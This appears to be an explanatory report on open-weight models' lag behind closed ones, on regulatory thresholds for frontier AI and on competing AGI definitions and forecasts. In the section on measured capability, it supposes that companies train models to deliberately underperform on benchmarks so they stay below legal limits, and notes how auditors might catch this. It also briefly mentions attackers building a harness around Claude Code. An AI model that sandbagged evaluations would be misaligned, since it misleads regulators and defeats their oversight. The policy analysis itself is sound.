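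On 1 May, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5 points. A direct comparison of the scores puts Kimi about five and a half months behind.

However, both scores are uncertain. Epoch AI therefore resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open-weight model beats a former leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up. By this rule, the average lag was four months. It would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed the higher score. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

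The 5% rule gives open-weight models the benefit of the doubt. The less certain a model's score is, the more easily it counts as having caught up with a recent leader, so poor data can make the lag look shorter. The gap in points doesn't have this problem. It averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart, so four months probably understates the lag.

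Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. The calculation also leaves out unreleased models, so it measures the gap to the best public model rather than the best model in existence.

### Private tests and newer comparisons

| Who measured the lag | Models and tests | Lag |
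|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January to May 2026; mixture of benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026; includes tests with unpublished questions | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, summer 2026; cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, September 2026; METR's task lengths | About 4.4 months |
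| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November and December 2026; Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model seemed roughly level with the leading American ones. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and the model fell behind on several that DeepSeek's report had left out, including a software test with unpublished problems. The comparison illustrates how much a developer can improve its model's apparent standing by choosing the tests.

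By another estimate, based on 17 benchmarks, open-weight models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Tuning and contamination probably explain much of the difference. But testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Poor hosting may therefore explain some of the extra lag on private tests.

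The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses its own tests but found a shorter lag than CAISI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model four months older on short cybersecurity tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. The lag for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that the lag may not keep shrinking, because the closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were a big step forward that GLM-5.2 had not matched.

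Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts open models' 4.4-month lag into a ratio of task lengths, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio assumes closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR's newer results suggest, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long. The difference in ability can therefore grow when the frontier advances faster, even if the lag in months stays constant.

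Raschka's comparison is the most recent. He counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights came out to the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

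The 64 days can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's four months. Raschka's figure is for a single strong model on the day its weights came out, when the lag is shortest, while Epoch AI's average includes the long waits between releases. His other examples range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon Ergo, with no clear trend. Cloutier and colleagues do find a trend, with open-weight models catching up twice as fast in each of three periods since 2022, but it rests on only three data points. The safest estimate is that the best open-weight models of late 2026 were three to eight months behind the best public ones, and nearer to eight on tests their developers couldn't prepare for. Research mathematics may be harder still for them, since the one open-weight entrant in October's First Proof test solved nothing.

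### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking skills

An open-weight developer can also have a more capable model than the one it publishes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company had first removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training.

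*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. It apparently kept its general coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can therefore lower one ability without making the model weak overall, and a general index may show little change. In such cases, a single estimate of how far open-weight models lag is misleading.

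Moonshot says that it doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability, and that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes the rare comparison of a model with and without the removal, but points out that outsiders can't check it because they have neither Moonshot's test nor the stronger version of the model. The 81% figure also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it, and anyone with the weights can train the model further.

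### Whether developers should disclose what unreleased models can do

Disclosure gives other people time to prepare. AISI describes the open-weight lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In the Mythos example, someone who learned of the model's general ability on the day of its public release had 148 days until the weights of a comparable model were available, while someone who learned of it at the end of training would have had 262 days.

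AI Frontiers adds that models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. Internal models are likely to be the first with serious cyber or biological abilities, and companies increasingly use them to build their successors, so a flaw in one could spread to the next. Lawmakers who know only the public models can't judge these risks. Competition makes the problem worse by giving companies a reason to withhold models that speed up research, since these are worth more to a company if its rivals can't use them.

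Secrecy also has advantages. A company needs time to test a model, and if it announces a remarkable ability, thieves learn which model is worth stealing and rivals learn that an approach works. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's report. But keeping a model secret doesn't guarantee that it is secure. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally made at least 52 of xAI's internal models accessible.

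These arguments for secrecy are much stronger for weights and training methods than for test results. A rival gains little from learning that a model solved 86 of 226 security challenges, but a hospital's security team might act on it. AI Frontiers proposes that companies tell the US government about their most capable internal systems and that CAISI begin its voluntary tests earlier in development. This would help officials without informing rivals, but the public would still not know what AI could do. Developers could at least publish, with each release, the date when they first had a model that capable. By then the date would be of little use to competitors, and outsiders could use it to measure the first of the two delays.

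## How thresholds should be defined, in law and in forecasts

A law requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do would have to specify which models it covers. Lawmakers could define them by training compute, by how close a model is to the best one, by its measured capability, or by the harm it would probably cause. Training compute is the easiest to check, but expected harm is closest to the law's purpose.

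### Training compute

The duties attached to the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

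The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same number and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards.

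*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that proxies such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct measures of ability. But developers can build increasingly capable models with the same amount of computing. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in Anthropic's policy example, then after 2.1 years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 10²⁴, far below a 10²⁵ threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore recommends using compute only to move models into stricter categories.

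A developer could also stop a training run just short of the limit and improve the model in ways the law doesn't count. Early rules focused on pretraining, the first and once by far the largest stage of training, but developers now gain much more from reinforcement learning and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. They could also get around the limit by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. A law could count the computing used to train the large model too, but companies would then argue about how to divide that computing among all the small models trained on its outputs.

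### Distance from the best model

*Frontier AI Auditing* prefers a definition that covers every system no more than a year behind the state of the art, at least for research and policy discussion. This keeps attention on what systems can do, and nobody has to update a number as the field advances.

The drawback is that the rule's coverage depends on the pace of progress. When record scores on Epoch AI's index rise by 14 points a year, the rule covers every model within about 14 points of the leader. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, it would cover only models within about 6 points, although those that dropped out would be as dangerous as before. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a rival releases a better one.

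A developer could escape a threshold based on general benchmarks by building a specialised system that scores badly on them but is excellent at, say, designing proteins. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests covering such systems with separate thresholds for particular risks. It also suggests letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions, since any simple threshold will include some harmless models.

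### Measured capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That criticism is fair as long as the thresholds have no specified values, because the "evolving limits" OpenAI proposes could rise whenever a company approached them.

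A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a quantity to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

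A lower value means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If the score uses natural logarithms, it corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

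Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate and quotes a METR employee who makes this point about efficiency. But outsiders can't repeat a test on OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI published the code, it would end up in other models' training data. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their scores to a common unit, such as loss per character. The largest problem is linking prediction to danger, because nobody knows what log-perplexity on source code a model needs before it can help a novice recover a virus.

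Companies want high scores on a leaderboard, but a company close to a legal limit would want low ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests using something like the Epoch index with some private benchmarks, and warns that companies might train models to underperform. The group expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of such training. A company could also leave its model's perplexity unchanged and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead.

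Another problem with indices is that a model's score can change. A limit of 168 on Epoch AI's index would have permitted GPT-6 Astra at its launch, when it scored 166, and prohibited it in November, when it scored 169. A law that uses an index would have to name the edition.

### Expected harm

AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the ideal rule, though hard to carry out well. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a set level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

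Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. This is close to the 40% that AI Futures Project gives as an example of what a careful American effort might achieve while staying ahead of China. Over three years, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 66%, so a rule meant to slow development also needs a limit on total risk. AI Futures Project admits that 1% is enormous by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours, and 1% a month is roughly 14,000 times that rate.

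The rule would reward companies for reducing danger however they did it, including by using safer but less efficient designs. But nobody can check an estimate of the risk of an event that has never happened. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The company fails if the government uses the average, 1.2%, and passes if it uses the median, 0.5%. Companies would press assessors to lower their figures, and AI Futures Project adds that a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

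A workable law would probably combine these thresholds, using compute to determine which developers must submit to testing and measured capability to determine which safeguards they need. Expected harm is the right basis for choosing the capability levels, but it is too uncertain to be the only trigger.

### Gains that a limit on models misses

All four lines usually apply to a model, but people can make a model more capable without changing it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, divides these gains into three kinds.

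Inference gains come from using more computation when the model runs. A method that combines many of a model's attempts let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform about as well as o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Systems gains come from tools and harnesses. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate harness around Claude Code to carry out attacks. Anyone can copy a good harness once it is published.

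Asset gains come from things that the model's developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on software flaws. These gains are the hardest to estimate because few people can study them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

The underlying model still limits what a system can do, however good its harness. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models remain useful, but they also want rules for the companies that build systems on top of them and for the cloud services that run them. Most of the paper's contributors work for a company that sells models, so they have an interest in sharing responsibility with others. The evidence still supports them, since the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could do rose from 2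 hours to 14 with a larger token budget alone.

Goemans and colleagues also propose a better question for testers: what could an actor with given resources get out of the model in a given time? For example, a threshold might be defined by what a team with $100,000 and three months could achieve. Such a threshold would still miss a harness that nobody had thought of, so testers would have to repeat the assessment after release.

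### A wait before a stronger model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies that would include speed limits on AI improving AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has adopted its own 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, but allows safety and security work during it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls this wait an experiment and says it may grow longer.

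The law would first have to specify what the new model must be stronger than. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8 points more on Epoch AI's index than Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, and 5 points more than its best rival, GPT-6 Astra. If "much stronger" meant at least 6 points, Fable 5.2 would have to wait under the first comparison but not the second.

Companies could also avoid the wait by taking small steps. Suppose a company builds models that score 160, 164, 168 and 172. Each is 4 points better than the one before, so none would have to wait under a 6-point rule, although the last is 12 points better than the first. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would fix this. If the last model to complete a wait scored 160, the 168-point model would have to wait.

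When the waiting period starts matters as much as the margin. If it started at the end of pretraining, it could end before the company had finished reinforcement learning, and so cause no delay. If it restarted with every later update, a company that updated its model monthly could never use the model for research.

The law would also have to define which work counts as improving the next model. A tool that finds errors in training code makes a model safer and speeds up its development. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from other research. It proposes that companies publish most of the work they count as safety research, so that any gain in capability would help their competitors too.

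At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 14-day wait would put the models used for research only about half a point behind. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put them 2 to 3.5 points behind, roughly the margin of error for a leading model's score. AI Futures Project's own version would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would put them about 10 points behind. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it for research. But a company could still improve the harness around its old model during the wait, unless the law covered that too.

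### Definitions of general intelligence

Lawmakers and forecasters also use much broader thresholds, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). People have defined it in incompatible ways.

| Definition | Standard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | Five levels of performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", across a wide range of non-physical tasks | No fixed test |
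| Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025 | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Ten abilities, each worth 10% |
| Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do | A set of such tasks, followed by a search for failures |
| Demis Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911 |

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with skilled adults. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The paper separates how good a system is from how general it is, which most discussions of AGI confuse. But it doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many a system could fail, so two people could put the same model on different levels.

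*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, is much easier to apply. It takes ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed, from a theory of human intelligence and tests each separately. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The total can therefore mislead. As the paper points out, a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything it learned yesterday. For most jobs, a minimum score on every ability would be a better threshold than a total.

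Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested a test for Minimal AGI that deals with this. After a system passes a set of ordinary cognitive tasks, a team spends months looking for others that most people can do and the system can't. If the team finds none, the system passes the test. The test is strict, because a system could fail over one odd weakness even if it is better than people at nearly everything else. The result would also depend on how hard the team looked.

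The 1911 test, which Hassabis proposed, would assess originality by checking whether a model trained only on text from before 1912 can derive general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so the model couldn't have copied it. Sarnak's test with the Ramanujan conjecture is similar. There is far less text from before 1912 than modern models need, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data. The people running the test would also know the answer and could give it away in their prompts. Almost no human physicist would pass, so the test is a poor way to decide whether a system has ordinary human abilities.

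### Whether any single milestone matters

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will have sudden effects on society. A nuclear test shows everyone at once that a weapon works, but nothing comparable would happen on the day a system met some definition of AGI. Companies would still need years to reorganise their work around it, as they did with electricity and computers.

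The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. AI solved famous mathematical problems before METR found it useful for designing evaluations, and there was no agreed moment when it became general. The strongest exception would be AI that can do AI research, since its developer could use it immediately, without waiting for the rest of the economy. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests this effect is real, though it appeared gradually and the company noticed it late.

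Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, thresholds can be useful in law. Drivers don't suddenly become impaired at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, but the limit works because police can measure it and drivers know the penalty in advance. A law on AI also needs a measurable threshold and a penalty known in advance, but the threshold doesn't have to mark the moment when everything changes.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

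Forecasts are a good test of a definition, because if it is vague, people will argue about whether the forecast was right. In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon METR would have reported by then was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40 hours.

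Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, 4 hours 49 minutes, and had been released 13 months before the end of 2026. A doubling time of seven months implied a horizon of 18 hours by then. METR's trend for models since 2023 implied 26 hours, and its trend since 2024 implied 62. Cotra started from the long-run trend and added a little in case progress had sped up.

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February and solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On 5 March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November result of about a working week is at the top of her January range and less than half her March figure. Her March forecast therefore looks too high, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then. Cotra had expected the change but hadn't adjusted her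 forecast for it.

Her other January forecasts were also too low. She expected a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's index, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 with more than a month to spare. She thought AI probably wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May arguably met that standard, although mathematicians had streamlined the proof, so a strict reader might not count the paper as written "from scratch". The previous year, Cotra had erred in the other direction, overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark.

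Cotra also doubts that hours will remain a useful unit. People can rarely divide a one-hour debugging task, but they can split a months-long project into parts and delegate them. If AI agents learn to do the same, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any length, and a threshold of 1,000 hours would add little. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring how long a large team of people would need.

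### Why forecasts of AGI are decades apart

In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about a demanding milestone. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives their median dates for it.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
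| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

Legg's estimate comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, and Hassabis's from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. The two DeepMind founders' estimates differ from the panel's by about twenty years, but they may not disagree that much, because Legg's milestone is easier to reach. It requires only what people can typically do, while the panel's requires better work than nine professionals in ten, in every occupation. An AI system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, engineers and accountants but only the average therapist would have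 reached Minimal AGI long before, yet would still fail the panel's test.

The panel's dates also assume that the milestone will come this century. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of that, a median date of 2050 means only a 40% chance that the milestone will come by 2050.

The two groups on the panel answered the same question, and their medians were three years apart. This suggests that the choice of milestone explains much of the twenty-year gap, although forecasts varied a lot within each group. The rest probably comes from who the forecasters are and when they answered. Legg and Hassabis run or helped found an AI company and gave their estimates after the summer's mathematical results, while the panel answered before those results. Hassabis's milestone is also closer to the panel's than Legg's is, so wording explains less of his disagreement with the panel.

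Forecasts by one person are better evidence of how much definitions matter, because the forecaster's temperament and information stay the same. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She gave 5% for AI better than the top human expert in every field, and 2.5% for AI that could survive and grow without people. All three sound like "transformative AI", but the highest probability is four times the lowest.

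The required success rate can make an even bigger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon of hours or days. A working year of 2,000 hours is 250 times as long as an eight-hour working day. That is about eight doublings, or about 29 months at METR's recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Two people who agree about AI progress could therefore give dates more than two years apart if one sets the threshold at 50% reliability and the other at 90%.

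Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without an agreed test for whether the prediction had come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but had to write its own precise version before it could assign a probability of about 6%. It also said that Anthropic should ideally have predicted some intermediate steps, which would have let others check the forecast before the deadline.

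### What to settle in advance

Most of these disputes would be smaller if people who set a threshold specified six things before anyone ran a test. For the claim that AI can do a working week of software engineering, they might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | 200 unpublished software projects, each of which took three hired engineers about 40 hours |
| Budget | $2,000 and 72 hours per project |
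| Permitted help | Any harness and web access, but no human guidance after the start |
| Success rate | At least 114 of 200 projects, with one attempt at each |
| Judge | Outside engineers who don't know whether a person or a model did the work |
| Date | Any model that the testers can run by 31 December 2027 |

The figure of 114 allows for chance. If a model passed exactly 100 of the 200 projects, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 43% to 57%. With 114 passes, the lower end of the interval is just above 50%.

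Timing three engineers on every project in a test like this would take 24,000 hours of work, or $2.4 million at $100 an hour. A test with 50 projects would cost $600,000, but a model would have to pass 32 of them, or 64%, to give the same confidence. A legislature might decide that the cheaper test is good enough to require a safety report but not to ban a release.

The choice of budget also needs a reason. Cotra's default is roughly what a person would charge for the same task, which suits questions about employment. For questions about misuse, the budget should be what a likely attacker could afford. The $2,000 budget in the example is half what an engineer would cost at $100 an hour, so a model that passed would be both capable and cheaper than a person.

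The date has to cover unreleased models too. If a developer refuses to let the testers run its best model before the deadline, the testers should record that model's result as unknown, because it might meet the threshold even if the released models fail.
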